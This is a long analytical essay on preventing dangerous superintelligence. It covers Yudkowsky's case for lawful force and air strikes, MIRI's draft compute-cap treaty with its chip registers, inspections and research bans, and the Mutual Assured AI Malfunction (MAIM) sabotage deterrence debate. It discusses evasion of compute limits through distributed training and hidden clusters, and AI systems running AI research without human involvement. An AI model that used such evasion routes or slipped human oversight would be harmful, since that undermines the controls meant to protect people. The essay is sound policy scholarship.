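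His other objections from 2008 apply to the new plan too. He had warned that enhancing people far beyond the normal range might drive them insane, and that an evil enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. The plan also resembles Leitl's, and Finney's doubts about uploads apply to it. Those doubts are weaker here because enhanced humans would change much less than uploads, but the authorities would still have to decide whose judgement to trust at the end.

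MIRI's policy staff have since drafted such a ban as a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt until development can proceed without risks such as extinction. Another MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), compares several possible futures, including one in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. It concludes that every path except an internationally agreed halt seems to carry an unacceptable risk.

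### How sure he has to be

All of this depends on the chance of catastrophe being very high. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre has one chance in ten of starting a war that kills 5 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people. It then costs 500 million expected lives. Suppose it also has an even chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If that catastrophe is 95 per cent likely, the strike saves 3.8 billion expected lives. If it is 5 per cent likely, the strike saves 200 million, and the allies have done more harm than good. The two totals are equal at 12.5 per cent. (Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a strike at a lower figure.)

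People who think the danger is real but moderate can therefore consistently reject the air strikes. A reviewer for Lawfare praised the book's prose but thought its central thesis was unproven. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 2023 essay, objected to the reasoning. The commenter thought that asking governments to commit in advance to strikes, even on nuclear powers, was a reason to take warnings against "naive utilitarianism" seriously. This objection resembles Yudkowsky's in *Ends Don’t Justify Means* and Finney's warning to Leitl.

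### Is lawful force different in kind?

In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opponents of the movement accused it of "stochastic terrorism", meaning that if enough people hear frightening claims about AI, one of them will eventually attack somebody, even if nobody can predict who. Yudkowsky's critics could make a sharper accusation against him, because he had also said that governments should be prepared to destroy data centres. Someone who believes him and sees governments doing nothing might decide to attack a data centre themselves.

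Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replied that the force he wanted has "the shape of law". Governments announce a rule in advance, apply it to everybody, and use force only against people who break it, so anyone can stay safe by obeying. He wanted Altman to avoid this force, and hoped Altman would never have to fear violence except from his country, state, county and city, as before, with one new prohibition that applied to everyone on Earth.

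He had also drawn the line between lawful and unlawful force in his notes of March 2023. He insisted there that politics rests on force, and that writers who ask for a law should admit that police may shoot somebody who resists it. He did not think lawful force was always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he conceded that there was a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. But he thought that somebody who shot a city councillor over bad housing rules would be misusing language if he said the councillor had been violent first.

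The 2026 essay also contains the practical argument that a man with a truck bomb might destroy one data centre, but the others would keep running. AI would go on without Altman too. In the earlier example of ten equally dangerous projects, bombing one would achieve more if a treaty had already closed the other nine, because it might then prevent nearly all the remaining danger. Yudkowsky described the air strike as protection for a ban that was already working.

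He thought private violence actively harmed his cause. Some "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had been taunting their opponents for not acting on their beliefs, and he argued that they would never taunt them if they expected violence to slow AI down. The taunts are weak evidence, because people taunt others online for fun, or because they are sure that nobody will act. One commenter pointed out that a post Yudkowsky had quoted as a taunt was a joke making the same point as his.

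In answer to the accusation, Yudkowsky accepted that leaders have a duty to tell their supporters not to be violent. He also saw why people punish a movement that benefits from violence, since its leaders could otherwise send out assassins and disown them. But he thought nobody could answer for every disturbed person who might hear a warning, and that a society that kept quiet for fear of such people could not discuss any serious danger. He is right that the accusation would rule out too much. Warnings about nuclear war, abortion or climate change might also move somebody to violence, and few people would want to forbid them all.

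### What the critics answered

One of the best replies to Yudkowsky's essay came from a commenter who agreed that predictable punishment was better than vigilantism, but denied that state force is always predictable and private force always vigilantism. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to rules that the king was breaking. States also often make exceptions to their own laws, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

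A commenter from Russia found the distinction unintuitive, and realised the next day that this was because of where he lived. Russian laws on fraud and extremism, he wrote, are so broad that nearly everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes and call this the rule of law. Nobody can avoid that kind of lawful force by behaving well. Even so, he thought a ban on superintelligence might work in Russia if somebody convinced Vladimir Putin that AI threatened his hopes of a long life.

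These comments show that Yudkowsky should rely on his criteria, that force be universal, conditional, predictable and avoidable, rather than on the word "law". Within a country, a ban on superintelligence largely meets these criteria. Hardly anyone will buy billions of dollars' worth of chips by accident, so almost everybody can obey the ban without noticing it. He compared the ban to the limits on nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without a world dictatorship.

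The criteria are much harder to meet between countries. A government that never signed the treaty can predict an air strike and avoid it by giving up its data centre, but that isn't enough, since a mugger's victim can also avoid being shot by handing over his wallet. There is no authority that the target has accepted, or even a fair procedure for deciding whether its data centre is really dangerous. Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, but Iraq had signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and Israel had not. He thought the raid might have kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, although most of Braut-Hegghammer's evidence points the other way.

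His argument about corrupted hardware also applies to presidents and generals, who are among the people it was originally about. A treaty reduces this problem by making leaders agree on the rule before they know whom it will hurt. Some of the problem remains, because intelligence officers still have to decide whether a particular building breaks the rule, and their government may have other reasons for wanting to destroy it.

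Other readers noticed how much of the essay was about whether violence works, and some asked on Twitter whether it would be right if it did. Yudkowsky said he had not claimed that it would be, and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means*. One commenter was still dissatisfied, and thought that ordinary people are uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism would fail but no plain statement that it is wrong.

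The claim about failure is also disputed. One commenter thought that closing even one leading laboratory might gain months for negotiations, though he was arguing for local political efforts, not violence. Another said that violent movements sometimes win and then sanitize their history. A third, who had reviewed the research on protest, was about 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do, but he found no good evidence about movements that contain both. The 80 per cent figure will not much discourage a potential attacker who thinks his case is the exception. The rule of 2008 gives him a firmer reason to stop, because under it he should distrust his belief that he is the exception.

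Yudkowsky expected governments to reject his proposal and everyone to die as a result. One commenter asked what people should do when "the Law refuses to act". Another reader answered that private violence could stop AI only by defeating the American and Chinese armed forces, and that getting a law passed would be much easier.

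## Can limits on computing power take the place of force?

On 3 October 2000 Leitl answered Brian Atkins's objection about reading every line of code with an argument about hardware. If a machine stored too few bits, or could not change them fast enough, he argued, "even provably optimal software is not going to go beyond human scale". This would make policing much easier, because the authorities could ignore the code of anyone whose machine was too weak, though Leitl did not draw that conclusion himself.

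Leitl did not say how powerful a machine had to be, and he saw that someone could get around the threshold by spreading a program over many small machines, since "the Net as a whole is certainly adequate". Most detailed plans for restricting AI now also start from limits on computing power, and their critics point to the same loophole.

### Why chips are easier to control than code

Leitl's idea became practical once developers needed thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons for regulating computing power, or compute, rather than data or algorithms. Large data centres are visible, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Sellers can refuse to hand over chips because they are physical objects, and inspectors can count both the chips and the arithmetic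 operations, or FLOP, that they perform.

According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, so this advantage may shrink.

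Sastry and colleagues described tools, such as an international register of chips or a rule that several parties must agree before a risky training run, that governments could use for many purposes. They did not call for a ban, and they disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. Andrea Miotti and a co-author went further by drafting *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the most detailed proposal of this kind, a draft agreement of November 2025 with numbers for every step.

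### What the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. People have already downloaded many of those models, so governments could not prevent their use but might prevent major changes to them.

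The drafters would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing power it took to make. But developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, which could be too late. Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared choosing a limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

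The limit is very low by current standards. A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Setting a limit below what countries already have has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

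To train a model in the permitted middle range, a developer would have to hand over all the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials would therefore still read code, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, a tiny part of what Atkins had in mind.

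### Why the draft's authors count clusters of 16 chips

To enforce a limit on training, governments must know who has enough chips to break it. The time a training run takes is

T = C / (n × r)

where C is the compute needed, n is the number of chips, and r is the number of operations each chip performs per second. Scher and colleagues measure chips against the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and assume that it runs at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic. That makes r about 10^15. The table gives the resulting times and the dates by which they expect governments to have found clusters of each size.

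| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Governments find them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The draft permits unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster exceeds this limit if it has either more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Leitl had named the same two quantities. Someone with 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden one.

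Owners would have to keep larger clusters in declared buildings. Within 120 days, each government would give an international technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, because otherwise owners could report chips as broken and secretly repair them. Companies could keep their chips, but those with fewer than 1,000 would usually have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely.

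The table suggests that the 120-day deadline is optimistic. The drafters' own timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so a government honestly trying to comply could miss some of them.

### Inspecting known sites and finding hidden ones

Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were, because a centre with 100,000 of them could cross the forbidden threshold in an afternoon. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow a company to serve its customers but make training impractical. They could also measure electricity use, watch through tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

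The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Chips are harder to monitor than sealed containers of uranium because their owners want to keep using them, often for confidential work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that companies build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations. It also calls low-tech methods critical if governments need verification soon.

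Chips that could report their own activity would be less intrusive than resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Such chips could produce verifiable records of training. However, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they would reveal nothing about data centres that lacked them.

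To find undeclared centres, investigators could compare sales records with the register, interview technicians, and search satellite images for power lines and waste heat. They might also visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to hide a data centre. Whistleblowers would receive asylum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks for hidden rooms in declared data centres, but warns that investigators would struggle to find centres that were underwater or very well concealed.

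Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000. That is a serious weakness, since 1,000 hidden chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips.

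If a government suspected a hidden site, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the request would need the unanimous approval of an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. That rule would suit this agreement better, at least once the council had more members. While it had only two, each would have to give up its veto over inspections of itself.

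The draft makes up for some of this by letting both countries keep using their own spies and satellites. A veto would also make the other side suspicious, but the agreement is supposed to reduce suspicion.

### The rules in force

Existing rules use compute much more modestly, to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers of such models to publish their safety plans. Neither threshold prevents a developer that meets these duties from training an even larger model.

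At the federal level, President Biden ordered companies in 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and other countries, although the government has repeatedly changed the terms. These controls don't limit how large a model a company in the United States may train.

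The draft's limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation warned that officials might dismiss a ban on models too small to count as frontier models under current laws. He thought existing thresholds reflected what was politically possible rather than an analysis of safety. In the version of the draft published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still admit that the political will for it does not exist.

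### How quickly a limit decays

Even a perfectly enforced limit becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of k each year, a result that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C(t) = C₀ / k^t

after t years. Suppose the result takes 10^25 FLOP now. If k is 3, it will take 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, after three years. If k is 6, it will take 10^25/216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. The time until the requirement falls to a limit L is ln(C₀/L) / ln k. The table gives the results for several rates.

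| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after 3 years | Falls to 10^24 after | Falls to 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^24 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10^22 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

If the computing power needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, a model ten times over the limit would become legal to train, with permission, in about two years. After a little over six years, anyone could train it without telling the authorities.

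Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on research from 2024. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, cites estimates from 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* (2026). Comparisons of individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) imply anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

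These figures may exaggerate how fast a limit would lose its effect, because some of the progress may depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, a cap on compute would also slow the improvement in algorithms. But the figure is an extrapolation, and the period ends before the recent growth of "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by computing for longer.

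The decay must stop somewhere, because no program can beat optimal software. Leitl set his threshold at the minimum computing power that such software would need. A treaty with that limit would stay safe without ever having to lower it, but nobody knows how low the minimum is. People learn from far less data than current AIs do, which suggests that software could still improve a great deal. Another reader of the institute's explanation thought a superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in just over a day. He concluded that governments should plan so that they never have to enforce such a limit.

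### Banning research as well as large computers

Scher and colleagues would slow the decay by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. If the bans reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the requirement in the example would take more than twelve years to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, instead of two.

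The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Officials would interview these people about their work, track where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Forbidding knowledge has a precedent in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had no connection with the government.

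But a ban on research brings back Atkins's problem, which controlling hardware was supposed to avoid. A large project would be hard to staff in secret, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people looking for a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. The arguments from 2000 about policing programmers apply to such a group almost unchanged, including Finney's argument that secrecy would slow them down.

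Barnett adds that interviewing human researchers would achieve little if AIs could do the research. OpenAI has said it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AIs could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, but that judgement could quickly become outdated. Someone who already has an AI that can do the research could cause trouble without a large training run. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters and check what people use their AIs for. He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

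### Many small clusters

Leitl's loophole is now called distributed training. Someone would use many clusters, each small enough to avoid registration, and combine their work over the internet. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred clusters of that size would take about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose a lot of time, because chips must constantly share results during training and internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

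The draft already makes this illegal, because chips that work together on one task count as a single cluster wherever they are. However, such clusters are hard to find. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, which would make it harder for each one to hold its share of a large model. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although he thinks competent adversaries might disguise them. Otherwise, governments could lower the 16-chip limit, which would bring more people under surveillance.

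### Who is watched, and who is in charge

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could threaten privacy, expose commercial and military secrets, and concentrate power. They recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and impose controls in advance only when the risks are serious enough to justify them. They also recommend safeguards in each measure and regular reviews.

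The draft initially follows much of this advice. Few private people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so most would never meet an inspector. This is far milder than the world Bostrom imagined, where everyone wears a camera. But the decay calculation applies to clusters as well as training runs. At a factor of 3 a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip after three years to prevent the same results. Inspectors would then be watching people with powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues say this would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and give it as a reason to restrict research. So the privacy of ordinary people would depend on how closely the authorities watched a few thousand researchers.

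The drafters answer the objection about power by comparing their plan with the present course, on which they expect a private company to build a superintelligence controlled by one to ten people. Their agreement would prevent that, and the United States and China could each stop the other from loosening the rules. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but others will compare the agreement with ordinary life, in which no foreign official approves a company's software.

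The proposed agreement also offers poor terms to countries other than the United States and China, which could amend it without the other members' consent. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then surrender its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or let inspectors disable them. The drafters defend this arrangement as reflecting who has the power in AI. They expect other countries to join partly because members could buy chips and non-members generally could not.

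### When a government breaks the limit

Inside a country, a compute limit could replace force almost completely, since police can seize chips or cut off the electricity. Suppliers can also keep chips away from most foreign governments. A government that already has the chips is much harder to deal with. If it expelled the inspectors, it could use 100,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP within three hours and 10^26 in 12 days. Economic sanctions usually take much longer to have any effect.

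Governments could lengthen the warning by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose AI services that the drafters consider safe and useful. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each remotely and permanently shut down the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The two countries could also put the most important data centres in a third country, which could confiscate them.

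A reliable switch would stop a project as an air strike would, but without killing anybody. Each side would have to trust that its rival couldn't secretly disable the switch, and wouldn't use it in an unrelated quarrel over trade or Taiwan. Today's chips are not secure enough against a determined government to support that trust. Until they are, the drafters would rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on force. An attacker could find the exact locations of its targets in the register of chips.

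## Could states enforce limits by sabotage or air strikes?

The drafters of the chip treaty would use force only as a last resort. Others expect governments to threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty, and think the threat itself could keep the peace. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

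### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government that built and controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, and perhaps disarm their nuclear forces, while a government that lost control of one might get everybody killed. Because rivals would be in danger either way, the three expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. If the leading government expects this too, it has less reason to race.

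They describe an escalating series of measures: spying, covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally physical attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

The threat of attack can keep the peace only if a government can see a dangerous project, disable it in time, and do so without starting a larger war. To make all three more likely, the proposal calls for governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and to allow some inspection. It also calls for them to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying them.

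Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, couldn't tell whether the paper was making a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the paper, replying under their *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, admitted that it could have been clearer. The forecast is that states can cripple rival projects and have good reason to. The recommendation is that states keep their own projects vulnerable, even when technical progress would let them hide or protect them.

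Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later estimated probabilities for the forecast, with China as the saboteur. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be left nearly powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplied the three to get about 25 per cent, which he called the chance that this process slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes that delay, so the chance of it should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

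### Can a government see the danger in time?

A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who fired them. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that AI has no equivalent event. A company can make each model slightly better than the last, so no single step looks serious enough to justify a war.

Hendrycks has proposed a trigger that the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no people involved. He thinks this would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere. David Abecassis, who later helped to draft the treaty on chips, disagreed in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He drew on the literature about deterrence to list seven conditions, and thought MAIM failed mainly on the three about the red line: nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the other side must be able to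 monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is.

Abecassis worried that a recursion would be too late a signal. If it could produce a superintelligence very quickly, a rival would have almost no time between learning of the project and being at its mercy. An earlier signal is hard to define because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a limit meant to stop the research would also block useful products. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside, largely through spies.

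Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis found this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see until the inspectors arrive. The government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail over projects that might be harmless.

Spies could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagined American spies noticing that China was stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it was close to a breakthrough, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop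 than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold added that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets to get ahead, and that a government expecting sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

False alarms would be common even if the spies were good. Suppose a rival is really on the verge of a decisive breakthrough in one year out of twenty. Suppose also that the spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and, mistakenly, in 10 per cent of the others. Over 200 years there would be 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. (These rates are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.)

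*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered several of the critics. It said that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. It also denied that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Governments could clarify their limits in continuing talks, and if the talks failed, they could use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other side had gone too far.

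This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold. But people who attack a power grid know they are doing so, while engineers who let AIs take over a little more of the research each month may not think they have crossed any line. Their government may not be following closely enough to judge. Most of the leading AI companies are also planning to do what the proposal treats as a trigger, as Hendrycks and Khoja themselves observe.

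### Would sabotage stop the project?

The same month as the paper, three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, published a critique titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that the threat was credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated their objection that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He added that if one side reached superintelligence before the attack, it could prevent the attack.

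Abecassis thought that sabotage would slow a project but not end it. Developers who noticed the damage could go back to their last saved copy, and even the Stuxnet worm had damaged only a minority of Iran's centrifuges. In two war games he cited, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

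Mutual sabotage of this kind may not help the side that is behind. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to finish and its rival needs 30. If sabotage halves the speed of both, they need 48 and 60 months, so the leader still wins and its lead grows from six months to twelve. The world gains two years for safety research or a treaty, but the rival has as much reason as before to fear domination, and that fear was supposed to drive the arrangement.

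Specialists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades opponents that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades them that they will regret it even if it succeeds. MAIM is mostly denial. Rehman and colleagues observed that a government loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or another state sabotages it, so it may as well continue, because the sabotage might fail. Abecassis concluded that a threat strong enough to work would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that punishment is far more likely to lead to war.

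The comparison is too pessimistic if both sides stop. A government that gives up its programme because its rival has done the same no longer has to fear being dominated, while one whose programme is sabotaged may still face a rival that is racing. But the first government would need to know that its rival had really stopped, so the problem of inspection remains.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage is feasible today, even if that changes later. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could protect themselves, but only by spending time and money that they need for competing. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend that time and money, and its refusal to negotiate would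 show everyone its intentions.

Delaney and his fellow critics accepted much of this for the present, but they worried more about what would happen when projects became harder to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The advice not to fortify data centres is therefore very important to MAIM, but it is hard to follow because thieves and terrorists can use the same weaknesses as a rival government. The MAIM paper itself says governments should prevent dangerous AI from spreading to terrorists.

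### Would the conflict stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney thought the attacker might be the one deterred. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to consider this before sabotaging an American project, and consider it even more carefully before firing a missile at a data centre. They might decide that they feared nuclear war more than American domination.

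Hendrycks and Khoja cited the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, this weakens their case elsewhere, because a vague nuclear threat that protects the American power grid could also protect American data centres. A state that wants to prevent sabotage could copy the policy, and Wildeford and Delaney suggested that the United States might do so by promising massive retaliation.

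Nobody can predict how a government would react, because states have not made their limits clear. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that a lead of several months could give one country a massive advantage and provoke strikes on its AI infrastructure. It also asks whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war if armies used their products.

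A version of the earlier inequality for judging a strike shows why a government might attack too early. Here p is the chance that a rival's project will lead to domination, s is again the chance that an attack works, D is the loss from being dominated, and W is the expected cost of the attack, including any war that follows. An attack looks worthwhile to a frightened government if

p·s·D > W, or p > W/(s·D)

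Suppose W is a tenth of D. The table shows how large p must be.

| Chance that the attack works | Chance of domination needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

A government that puts the chance of domination at 30 per cent would attack if it had an even chance of success. If it expected the rival to move its computers underground next year, cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent, it would see this year as its last opportunity. It might therefore attack on evidence it would otherwise want to check. The rival, knowing this, would have a reason to build its shelters in secret or to attack first. Arnold described the same spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

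More than two governments could be involved. Hendrycks and Khoja expected Russia, with its weak AI industry, to be tempted by preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Each extra government able to attack raises the chance that one of them will attack by mistake.

An attack may be most likely during a conflict that started over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Delaney remarked that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, Chinese attacks on AI sites in America would seem less outlandish.

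Hendrycks and Khoja argued that critics were blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. Governments would fear rivals they couldn't observe whether or not anyone had written a theory about it, they said, and their proposals for talks, inspections and gradual steps were meant to make panic less likely. When the RAND analysts called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total power was the coercive act and that sabotage was self-defence. They expected norms to change as governments understood the stakes, as norms had changed to accept nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

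Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning the theory wouldn't remove the fear. But the parts of their plan that would ease it, such as talks and inspections, don't require anyone to threaten sabotage, and the critics mostly support them. The disagreement is about whether the threat would push governments into talks or scare them away. They compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That programme lost most of its outside supervision after the attacks of June 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

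### Making AI harder to attack

Mazarr argued that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable to a first strike. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would keep up in AI while hiding, dispersing and defending its computers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, similarly proposed making the AI industry robust enough to survive a conflict.

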